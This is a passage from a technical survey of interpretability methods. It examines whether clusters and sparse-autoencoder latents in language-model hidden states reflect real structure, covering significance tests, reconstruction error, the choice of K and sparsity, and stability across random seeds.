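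In one dimension, the best split of a single bell curve explains $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance, so a score of 64% is no evidence of two clusters. Points spread evenly along a line score 75%. With enough of these points, SigClust would reject a single Gaussian even though the line has no clumps, so rejection doesn't have to mean that the data contain separate groups. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) notes more generally that data such as uniform data may not count as a single cluster when a cluster is defined as a single Gaussian. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) instead compares the data with a distribution that has a single peak but need not be Gaussian.

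SigClust can also miss a real group when it is much smaller than the other, a weakness that *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) addresses. If 1% of the points form a group ten standard deviations from the rest, separating it explains only about 50% of the variance. Splitting a single bell curve in half explains 64%, so the test does not detect the group. This matters for language, where many concepts are rare.

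There seems to be no published result from either test on a language model's hidden states, although one may exist. With a sample as large as 100 million hidden states, SigClust would probably reject a single Gaussian because of departures too small to matter. It would be more informative to report how much more variance the clusters explain in real data than in matched Gaussian data.

Recent work often chooses the number of clusters in other ways. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) averages the hidden states in each sentence of a model's reasoning and sorts the averages into 12 clusters. One cluster accounts for 14.0% of the sentences where the model commits to an action, compared with 5.9% of sentences at matching positions in the same decisions. This is evidence that the cluster is related to commitment, but not that the hidden states form 12 groups.

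In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026), the researchers chose the K that brought the clusters' hallucination rates closest, on average, to 0% or 100%. Small clusters can reach extreme rates by chance. If half of all vectors carry the hallucination label at random, a large cluster will have a rate near 50%, while clusters of two will average 25 percentage points from the nearest extreme. Clusters of one are always at 0% or 100%. Shuffling the labels and repeating the search for K would show how much of the result is due to chance.

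### Reconstruction error in Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues made the broadest comparison of fit across these methods. They measured the mean squared error per dimension of their mixtures of factor analyzers, k-means and large public sparse autoencoders on 10 million hidden states from Wikipedia text. Lower error means a better fit, and errors are comparable only within a row.

| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture, 1K / 8K / 32K regions | K-means, 1K / 8K / 32K clusters |
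|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 / 0.896 / 0.800 | 1.530 / 1.265 / 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 / 4.678 / 4.477 | 7.629 / 6.622 / 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 / 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.007 / 0.006 / 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 / 0.051 / 0.045 | 0.086 / 0.074 / 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the autoencoders had lower error in every setting, but their table has exceptions. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the largest mixture has slightly lower error than the autoencoder. At layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, every mixture and every k-means run has lower error than the autoencoder, and k-means with only 1,000 clusters has less than a third of its error. That gap is large enough that it may reflect a problem with this autoencoder or the way it was run. In the other two rows, the autoencoder has clearly lower error.

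The methods also store different amounts of information about each token. K-means stores only a cluster number. A mixture with one dominant region adds ten coordinates, and a sparse autoencoder stores which latents are active and how strongly. The autoencoder can use a different combination of directions for every token, so its lower error is expected and doesn't show that the model itself uses those directions.

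Comparing mixtures with k-means reveals more about the shape of the data. A mixture with 1,000 regions stores about 11,000 vectors, counting centroids and local directions, yet it has lower error than k-means with 32,000 centroids at three of the four layers. At the fourth, layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two are equal after rounding. Hidden states evidently vary a lot within regions, along directions that a few coordinates can capture, so they probably don't form small, tight clumps around each centroid. But the mixture would also have lower error if the data were a single stretched cloud, and the comparison includes neither a one-region model nor matched Gaussian data to test this.

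Shafran and colleagues also see diminishing returns, because going from 8,000 to 32,000 regions reduced the error less than going from 1,000 to 8,000. This is partly because the first step multiplies the number of regions by eight and the second only by four. The mixture's error on Gemma-2-2B still falls more slowly per doubling in the second step. The slowdown is mild at layer 6, from 6.6% to 5.5% per doubling, and clearer at layer 18, from 4.8% to 2.2%.

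The drop in k-means error doesn't slow as clusters are added. At layer 6, the error falls by 6.1% per doubling of the number of clusters in the first step and 6.6% in the second, and the drop also speeds up slightly at Gemma's layer 18 and Llama's layer 22. By the formula for cubes, an evenly filled space with 20 to 30 dimensions would give about the same rate. If the hidden states formed a few thousand tight groups, the error should drop steeply until every group had a centroid and then level off. Three sizes are too few to rule out a bend in the error curve, and there could be far more than 32,000 groups, but these results don't point to a natural number of clusters.

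### How settings change the clusters

The number of clusters, K, also changes what the clusters seem to be about. Shafran and colleagues found that the share of narrow regions, those tied to a specific word or pattern, grew with K in both models, and much more so in Gemma-2-2B. As K grew, the local directions also separated meanings more often and grammatical forms less often. A researcher who reports that a model organizes its hidden states by topic, or by token, should therefore state the K used.

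Even with K fixed, the mixtures depend on how they are initialized. The final centroids were 72 apart on average when initialized from random vectors, 108 with the usual k-means initialization and 144 when initialized from randomly chosen hidden states. The k-means initialization gave the best fit of the three, but that doesn't prove it finds the best solution.

Exemplar partitioning has a distance threshold in place of K. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow obtained these region counts by changing only the percentile that sets it:

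| Percentile of pairwise distances | Regions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 203 |
| 8 | 325 |
| 4 | 1,193 |
| 2 | 5,129 |
| 1 | 20,295 |

The percentile threshold largely determines how many regions there are. Each halving from 8 to 1 roughly quadruples the number. The threshold has much less effect on how well the best regions detect labelled concepts.

If the data had separate clumps, the number of regions should stay the same over a range of distance thresholds. With one clump between 0 and 0.1 and another between 0.9 and 1, any threshold from 0.1 up to 0.8 gives exactly two regions. A percentile scale hides this plateau because half of all pairs are within a clump and half are between clumps, so the threshold jumps from about 0.1 to about 0.8 as the percentile passes 50. Plotting the number of regions against distance would therefore be a better check for clumps than listing it by percentile.

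Centring can change the results of methods that compare angles. The recipe token at (1, 0) and the English contract token at (0, 1) are at a cosine distance of 1. Adding 10 to every coordinate moves them to (11, 10) and (10, 11) and reduces the distance to less than 0.005. The shift wouldn't affect k-means on unscaled points, because the ordinary distance between the tokens stays the same. But scaling every hidden state to length 1 after the shift would bring the tokens close together for k-means too.

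Failing to subtract the mean can also inflate the measure of fit. For example, two points at 10 and 12 with a single centroid at 11 have a squared error of 2. Their total spread measured from zero is 244, so one cluster appears to explain 99% of it. Measured from the mean, the total spread is only 2, and the cluster explains none of it. This mistake had little effect in the Pythia comparison, but the choice of formula still mattered. Another researcher's k-means run on the same model gave a fit of 60% under one formula and 72% under another.

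The layer and the text change the number of clusters as well. Rumbelow ran exemplar partitioning on three kinds of text in Gemma-2-2B, with the percentile at 8 and a threshold set for each layer from general text. Chat gave 58, 73 and 89 regions at layers 4, 12 and 20. Code gave 42 to 44 across the three layers, and maths problems peaked at 62 at layer 12. General text gave 325 at layer 12. These counts also depend on the stopping rule, and Rumbelow didn't test a stricter one.

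A set of clusters therefore describes a model's hidden states on a particular body of text. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that their mixtures may assign an unusual hidden state to the nearest region even if the fit is poor. If the corpus contains little legal writing, a token from a contract will still be assigned to a region, but that region's label may have nothing to do with contracts.

### Clusters of similar size

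K-means also tends to divide large groups and merge small ones, even with a better starting point, because its objective counts every point. Suppose 900 tokens of a frequent word lie evenly along a line, with variance v. Splitting them in two reduces J by three quarters of 900v, or 675v. Merging two rare words with five tokens each, at distance D, increases J by only $2.5D^2$. Merging the rare words and using the freed centroid to split the frequent one therefore lowers J as long as the rare words are less than about 16 of the frequent word's standard deviations apart.

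Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026), in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, measured this effect on speech. They cut 4.5 hours of English recordings into words, averaged the hidden states of the speech model WavLM over each word, and clustered the results. They set the number of clusters to 8,372, the true number of different words. In real language a few words are very common and most are rare, but the k-means clusters were all of roughly similar size. BIRCH, a fast method that also groups points around centres, gave the same result. So did a Gaussian mixture with round clouds of fixed width, even though its prior allows cluster sizes to vary.

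The three methods scored 88 to 89 out of 100 for how similar the sounds within a cluster are, but only 26 to 34 for whether different instances of the same word end up together. Two other methods, which build clusters from pairwise similarities, scored 53 and 54 on the second measure and slightly higher than the first three on the first. They also did better than k-means in Afrikaans and French.

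Slabbert and colleagues set the graph method's similarity threshold using English development data. The results also come from speech recordings, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to a text model. But word frequencies are just as uneven in text, and the calculation for k-means holds for any data. Someone who inspects clusters one at a time would find them coherent and could miss that one word is split across dozens of them. The better methods need many pairwise comparisons, so they are hard to use on 100 million hidden states.

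### Two clusters or fifty-two

A recent dispute shows how much the number of clusters can vary between studies of the same kind of data. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. They clustered embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes for whole texts, rather than hidden states of the models that wrote the responses.

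Jiang and colleagues had shown their clusters in a two-dimensional plot. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, so Schaeffer and colleagues clustered the embeddings in 128 or 256 dimensions. Three methods gave these results:

| Method | How it chooses the number | Clusters per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model for directions | Best likelihood after a penalty for extra parameters | 20–52 |
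| HDBSCAN | Dense areas above a minimum size | 6–17 |
| Spectral clustering | Largest gap in the spectrum of a similarity graph | 4–23 |

For the topic of time, the mixture found 31 clusters in 128 dimensions, HDBSCAN found 11, and spectral clustering suggested 14. HDBSCAN's count was also very sensitive to the minimum cluster size. Raising that minimum from 5 to 50 responses reduced its median count across topics from about 32 to 4.

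Schaeffer and colleagues also obtained 2,150 responses from the original team, written by 43 models. The mixture model gave 42 or 44 clusters, HDBSCAN gave 5 and spectral clustering gave 4. On random subsamples of 750 responses, the numbers fell to 16–18, 2–3 and 1–3, respectively. Some deliberately coarse settings gave exactly two clusters on the full set. Whether the result is two clusters therefore depends on the method, settings and sample size.

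Reading the texts gave a clearer picture than any of these cluster counts. A language model labelled what each response compared time to, without using the embeddings. In the new data, 80.5% of responses mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In the original team's data, 90.2% mentioned rivers and only 3.3% weaving. Both datasets have one very common idea and many rare ones, a simple pattern that a cluster count describes badly. Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case against there being two clusters, but the results of their own methods vary too much to support another number.

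### The sparsity of an autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders don't require a number of clusters (K), but they do require a dictionary size and a sparsity level. The sparsity level, often called L0, is the average number of active latents per token. Researchers have usually treated it as a trade-off, because more active latents reduce the error but make the description more complex. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder with a different L0 learns the wrong features.

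In the recipe and contract example, each token could use only one latent, so tilting the French direction towards legal language improved the fit. The tilt can be much larger when two features often occur together. Suppose the legal and French features both have strength 1, their directions are at right angles, and four out of five legal texts are also French. If each legal text can use only one latent, the true legal direction leaves an average squared error of 0.8, and turning it about 41 degrees towards French lowers the error to 0.09.

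Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with known features. In one test, five features were each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the autoencoder started with the correct dictionary but moved away from it during training. Four of its latents picked up part of the fifth feature when that feature tended to occur with theirs, and a negative amount of it when it tended to be absent.

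In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88, so choosing the one with the lower error would mean rejecting the correct one. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it during training recovered the features, while starting too low left lasting errors.

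The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. They compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(w_i,w_j)\rvert$$

Here h is the number of latents and $w_i$ is the direction of latent i. Latents that mix in the same features become more alike, which raises this number. In the artificial data it was lowest at the correct L0. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Single latents or small sets also predicted labelled concepts best around that L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their latents may often be mixtures of features.

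This lets researchers reject some settings without labels, which gives a choice of L0 more support than most choices of K have. But the argument that L0 has a correct value assumes that hidden states are sums of separate features. A concept like hue, which varies around a circle, may have no correct number of latents. The check is also imprecise. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. They suspect that at layer 12 an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single setting would suit the whole dictionary.

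## Whether clusters recur across random seeds

Two k-means runs on the seven recipe and contract tokens assigned the French contract token to different clusters, although only the starting centroids had changed. One disputed token on a border doesn't undermine the view that models form regions. But if most clusters disappeared with a new seed, it would be hard to attribute them to the model.

### What changes between runs

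Rerunning the algorithm with a different seed keeps the method and hidden states the same but changes the starting centroids, initial weights or processing order. This tests whether the method reliably reaches one solution. Rerunning it on hidden states from other passages of similar text tests whether the solution depends on the passages. Retraining the language model with a different seed tests whether models trained in the same way form the same groups.

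Clusters can recur across random seeds but change when the data are resampled. If 1,000 hidden states for hue are placed at random around a circle and K = 2, chance unevenness makes one cut slightly better than the rest. Someone who restarts k-means many times and keeps the best result will therefore get nearly the same cut with every seed. In a fresh sample of 1,000, the best cut will be at a different angle.

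Now take ten tight, equally common clumps that lie far apart, and start k-means with K = 10 from ten hidden states picked at random. The chance of picking one from each clump is $10!/10^{10}$, or about 1 in 2,756. From many of the other starts, the algorithm gets stuck with two centroids in one clump and a single centroid shared between two others. The runs disagree, even though every sample has the same obvious best answer. (Smarter ways of choosing the starting centroids reduce this problem.)

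When two models are trained from different seeds, the 17th coordinate of one model's hidden states need not correspond to the 17th coordinate of the other's, so the angle between a centroid in one model and a centroid in the other doesn't show whether the clusters match. A researcher can instead run the same text through both models and check whether the same tokens cluster together.

### Two ways to measure agreement

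The adjusted Rand index compares memberships. Take two clusterings of the same n points. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of points in cluster i of the first and cluster j of the second, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the cluster sizes. The index counts the pairs of points that both clusterings put together, subtracts the number E expected by chance, and rescales the result so that identical clusterings score 1:

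$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\Big]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom n2}$$

For the seven tokens, one k-means run gives clusters of four and three, and the other gives three and four. Each clustering puts 9 of the 21 pairs together. Six pairs are together in both clusterings: the three pairs of recipe tokens and the three pairs of English contract tokens. The number expected by chance is 9 × 9 / 21, or about 3.9. The index is therefore (6 − 3.9) / (9 − 3.9), or about 0.42. The score is low even though only one token changed clusters, because that token is a seventh of the data set.

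The other common measure compares centroids, or the directions of latents. It computes the cosine similarity between every centroid in one run and every centroid in the other, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to efficiently find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. In the example, the centroids are (2, 0.5) and (0, 2) in one run and (2, 0) and (0.5, 2) in the other. Pairing the centroids in the order listed gives a cosine of 0.97 for both pairs, while the opposite pairing gives 0.47 and 0.

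The same two runs score 0.42 on memberships. They score 0.97 on centroids because moving the French contract token turns each centroid by only about 14 degrees. Centroids can also have close counterparts just because both runs spread them through the same cloud of points, so a high matched cosine is weaker evidence of recurrence than a high adjusted Rand index.

### Cross-seed tests of clusters

In the most direct test on a language model, Rumbelow ran exemplar partitioning on the same text in five different orders, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and keeping the threshold and centre fixed. A run stops once new hidden states stop producing new regions, so changing the order can also change part of the sample. The test therefore varies more than the algorithm's seed.

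Rumbelow paired regions between runs by the cosine similarity of their means, and defined a region's stability as its average similarity to its partners. Stability varied a lot from region to region, and a statistic from a single run predicted much of the variation:

$$D_i=\log_{10}\big(|C_i|\,c_i^2\big)$$

Here $|C_i|$ is the number of members in region i. The coherence $c_i$ is the length of the average of the members' unit directions, which is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller the more they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.6 has a D of 2.6, while one with five members and a coherence of 0.95 has a D of 0.7. The rank correlation between D and stability was 0.67 to 0.69 at all three settings.

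| Percentile of pairwise distances | Average number of regions | Matched cosine, lowest fifth by D | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,934 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1,237 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 303 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so even the most reliable regions shift noticeably between runs. It is also unclear how much of the similarity comes from the model. A finished run leaves nearly every hidden state within the threshold of some exemplar, so an exemplar from one run will usually have a neighbour in another, whether or not the data contain clumps. The scores would need to be compared with scores from null data, which Rumbelow doesn't include.

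The success of D also has a fairly ordinary explanation. The number of members alone has a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with stability, so coherence adds little. Averages over more members are less noisy, and this would be true even for arbitrary pieces of a smooth cloud. D is a practical way to set aside regions that a rerun probably wouldn't reproduce, but it doesn't identify which regions are real.

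*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) used k-means with K = 4 to group 1,625 problems that language models had failed to solve. It grouped them by three statistics of token probabilities, so the result is not a stability test on hidden states. The statistics measure how much of the failed attempt departs from what an earlier checkpoint of the model would have predicted, how concentrated the departures are, and how much the model's log-probabilities vary at the sharpest departure.

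Islah and colleagues then repeated k-means from 50 random starts and assigned 251 problems from another model to the resulting clusters. In 42 of the 50 runs, the same cluster received most of these problems as in the original analysis. This supports their conclusion about that model, but it doesn't test whether the whole grouping recurs. The result differed in the other 8 runs, even with only four clusters in three dimensions.

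Nobody seems to have published a cross-seed test of Gaussian mixtures on a language model's hidden states. Shafran and colleagues' mixtures changed with the method used to choose starting centroids, but that compares methods rather than seeds. The nearest evidence on mixtures comes from neuroscience. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to images. Each network has a vector of weights for each neuron, and the researchers clustered these vectors to look for types of neuron.

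They fitted mixtures with 5 to 60 components. When they changed only the mixture's seed, agreement, measured by the adjusted Rand index, fell sharply as the number of components grew. When they kept the mixture's seed fixed and retrained the network with a new seed, agreement was even lower. Someone who varied only the mixture's seed would therefore have overestimated how well the groups recur. If language models behave similarly, mixtures with thousands of components could be very unstable, although the mouse data came from different networks and far fewer vectors.

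Nellen and colleagues also added a loss during training that pulled the vectors into clusters. This doubled the agreement between networks, but agreement never peaked at any particular K, and they concluded that the mouse visual cortex probably has no distinct functional types. In one marmoset retina with two well-separated cell types, however, k-means, the mixture model and the new method all recovered the types perfectly. This suggests that the stability of the clusters these methods find can depend on whether the data contain distinct groups.

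No comparable test exists for language models trained from different seeds, but Rumbelow compared regions across two unrelated models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method takes the text behind a region's exemplar and finds the region that contains this text in the other model. It then maps that region's exemplar text back to the first model and counts a match only if the text falls in the starting region. Instruction tuning separated harmful from harmless prompts almost completely in Gemma, and the same separation appeared in Llama, where it reached 100% at the best layer. One broad division therefore recurs in both models, but this falls far short of showing that thousands of regions do.

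### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders much more thoroughly. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30% of latents were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

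New latents kept appearing as more autoencoders were trained. With nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Rarely active latents were the least likely to recur. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function's many local minima, but they say one might have expected different minima to share more latents.

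Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. All of them saw the same hidden states in the same order. For each latent in one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that contained a latent with a similar direction:

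$$\hat p_i=\frac1{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(w_i,w_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance if directions are spread evenly through the space. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would then have a cosine of about 0.14.

The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few latents were close to the average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The overlap may be higher than in the earlier work because GPT-2 is smaller than Llama 3 8B, the dictionary has an eighth as many latents, and a match here requires only similar decoder directions.

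The unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they responded more often to spelling. When a language model wrote short explanations of the latents, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy.

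Unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off random sets of stable latents with switching off sets of unstable latents four times as large, since unstable latents are less active. Switching off the unstable latents barely changed the variance explained and modestly affected GPT-2's next-word predictions. Switching off the stable ones worsened both much more.

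How stable the latents are depends on the type of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with a penalty on strengths | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 4% | 60% |

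The older design is the most stable but fits worst, so choosing an autoencoder by stability alone would mean accepting more error. However, a more stable autoencoder doesn't always fit worse. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the largest TopK setting and has a third as many unstable latents. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

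In the most informative comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the hidden states of an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, using the same method as for the trained model. Few of these latents were stable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The autoencoder's design alone therefore can't explain why latents recur, and something GPT-2 acquires in training makes them do so. No one has run an equally good test on clusters.

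Small dictionaries are much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the kinds of step that reasoning models take. They averaged the hidden states within each sentence of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning and trained an autoencoder with only 15 latents on the averages. Across five seeds, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886.

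Venhoff and colleagues describe such a small autoencoder as a clustering method, so this result is one of the better signs that coarse groups of hidden states can recur. They reasonably infer that the shape of the data determines the categories more than the seed does. It doesn't follow that the model has 15 kinds of reasoning step, because their scores for how well a set of categories described the reasoning kept rising with larger dictionaries, and they chose the size where the gains slowed.

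### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent that doesn't reappear in a second run may still describe something that run also found. Suppose three features vary freely in a three-dimensional part of the space. One autoencoder might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might use (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to each other. Both sets span the same three dimensions, but the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so none match at a threshold of 0.7.

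Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability. They trained a classifier to recognise a run's unstable latents from their directions, and it worked almost as well on the latents of other runs, with an F1 score of about 0.7. They also found that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents captured the unstable latents of other runs well. Individual latents changed with the seed but lay in the same part of the space.

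Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills. By this measure, the unstable latents occupied 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, and the stable latents occupied about 80%. Some of this difference is expected, because there were five times as many stable latents to fill the space. The hidden states may also vary more in some dimensions than in others, and the unstable latents would then tend to share those dimensions in every run.

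Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that the explanation can hold. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 features almost every time, while the latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The 20 features were as real as the others, so failing to recur doesn't make a feature an artifact. But if a researcher named the individual latents in the plane, another run would usually not reproduce them.

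A perfectly reproducible mixture of factor analyzers could also look unstable if its local directions were matched one by one. A cross-seed test of these mixtures should compare subspaces and memberships instead.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of autoencoders from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. Some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction and aren't pure noise.

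### A method designed for consistency

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the instability to the encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates all the latent strengths in one quick pass, and training then adjusts the dictionary to suit these imperfect estimates. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and solves a separate optimization problem for each hidden state:

$$z(x)=\arg\min_{z\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-Wz-b\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

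The columns of W are the latent directions and b is an offset. The penalty λ selects a few latents but shrinks their strengths, so the method refits those strengths without the penalty. Finally, it updates W with an extra loss term that pushes apart latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of sparse autoencoder on two small language models and two vision models, using three seeds for each setting. The average matched cosine between ConSDL dictionaries from different seeds was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for the autoencoders but only 2% higher than the best of them. The improvement was larger for activation strengths, whose correlation across seeds was 0.78, 36% above the autoencoder average and 13% above the best autoencoder. The extra optimization slows training, and nobody has yet shown that the gains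 carry over to models with billions of parameters.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether consistent dictionaries were correct, using 16 artificial data sets made from known directions. Agreement across seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, which supports using consistency as a guide when the truth is unknown. But these data were sparse sums of fixed directions, and the correlation could be much weaker for hidden states that aren't. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove recovery.

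A dictionary can become more consistent by repeating a few easy directions. In tests on a vision model, a version of ConSDL without the refitting and the extra loss term had a matched cosine of 0.84, higher than the full method's 0.78 at a similar sparsity. But about three quarters of the reduced version's 12,288 latents were near-copies of other latents. An average cosine is of little use unless the researcher also checks for duplicates and latents that never activate.

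Groups of latents recurred more consistently than single latents. Choi and colleagues clustered the vision model's latent directions with k-means and compared the centroids across runs. A score of 1 means the centroids agreed as closely as they do when k-means is rerun on one dictionary. ConSDL scored 1 with 192 latents per cluster and 0.88 with three. This fits the results for subspaces and for the 15-latent autoencoder, where the broad layout of the space also seems to vary less across seeds than its details do.

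### Why a probe always gives the same answer

Linear probes have none of these problems with the algorithm's seed. Add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the logistic loss, and consider any small change of the probe in which w moves in the direction v and b in the direction c. The second derivative of the loss along this change is

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N p_n(1-p_n)\,(v\cdot x_n+c)^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

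Every term is zero or positive, and all of them are zero only when v and c are both zero. The loss therefore curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Training that runs long enough ends at the same probe, whatever the starting weights.

This perfect agreement across seeds is not evidence that the concept is real. If a researcher shuffles the labels, so that "French" and "not French" fall on tokens at random, the penalized loss still has one minimum and every seed still gives the same probe. Training on a fresh data sample would reveal the problem, because new random labels would produce a different direction.

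### From stability to real structure

Clusters can be perfectly stable and still wrong for a similar reason. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) defines instability as the expected disagreement between the clusterings of two samples from the same source. For an algorithm that always finds the clustering with the lowest objective, such as J for k-means, instability goes to zero as the samples grow if the source has one best clustering. If a symmetry of the source turns one best clustering into a different one, instability remains however large the samples are. Neither condition is stated in terms of the true number of clusters.

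K-means can give perfectly stable clusters even when K is wrong. For example, if three tight, equally common clumps lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and K = 2, K-means has to merge two neighbouring clumps. Merging the left pair adds only a quarter as much to J as merging the right pair, so with enough data every run merges the left pair. If the last clump is at 2 instead of 3, merging either pair adds the same amount to J, as with the three clumps at the corners of a triangle, so K = 2 becomes unstable although there are still three clumps.

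Clusters can also be stable when K is too large. With K = 4 and three clumps, k-means has to split one clump, and if one is wider than the others, it will split that one every time. The split varies from sample to sample when the clumps are identical, because they are tied. The case with two yes/no features and K = 3, where k-means could split either side, is the same kind of tie and would disappear if one side were slightly more common.

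Symmetry can also hide real groups. For the ring of points around a ball, K = 2 is correct, but k-means cuts across the ring instead of separating it from the ball. The ring and the ball have the same mean, so separating them explains none of the variance. Any rotation of the best cut is equally good, so each new sample gives a different cut. K-means also cuts the circle of hues in half at an angle that changes with the sample. If the angles are random, the average adjusted Rand index between the clusterings from two samples is 1/3. The two halves are not a genuine part of how the model represents colour, although the circle may be.

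Exact symmetry is rare in real data, so with enough hidden states and a perfect search, nearly every K would produce stable clusters, including most wrong values of K. Real algorithms search imperfectly, especially with thousands of clusters, so the instability researchers observe comes from both near-ties in the data and failures to find the best solution. The ten clumps at the start of this section were unstable only because the search failed to find the best solution. A real cluster may therefore change from seed to seed, and an algorithm may divide a smooth cloud into the same pieces every time.

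Stability is better evidence when null data score much lower under the same procedure, as the untrained GPT-2 did. For clusters, a suitable null would be a Gaussian cloud matched to the activations. It would still score above zero, because k-means with K = 2 cuts a long cloud in nearly the same place every time. Running exemplar partitioning or a mixture model with several seeds on both the activations and the Gaussian cloud would show how much of a matched cosine of 0.8 is due to more than the cloud's overall shape.

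## Whether people can recognise meaning in clusters

A cluster can recur in every run without its members sharing anything a reader would notice, so researchers also test whether a person, or a language model standing in for one, can tell what a cluster is about. Clusters score well on these tests, but so do some autoencoder latents that had little chance to learn concepts. A high score therefore means little without a comparison.

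### How researchers score meaning

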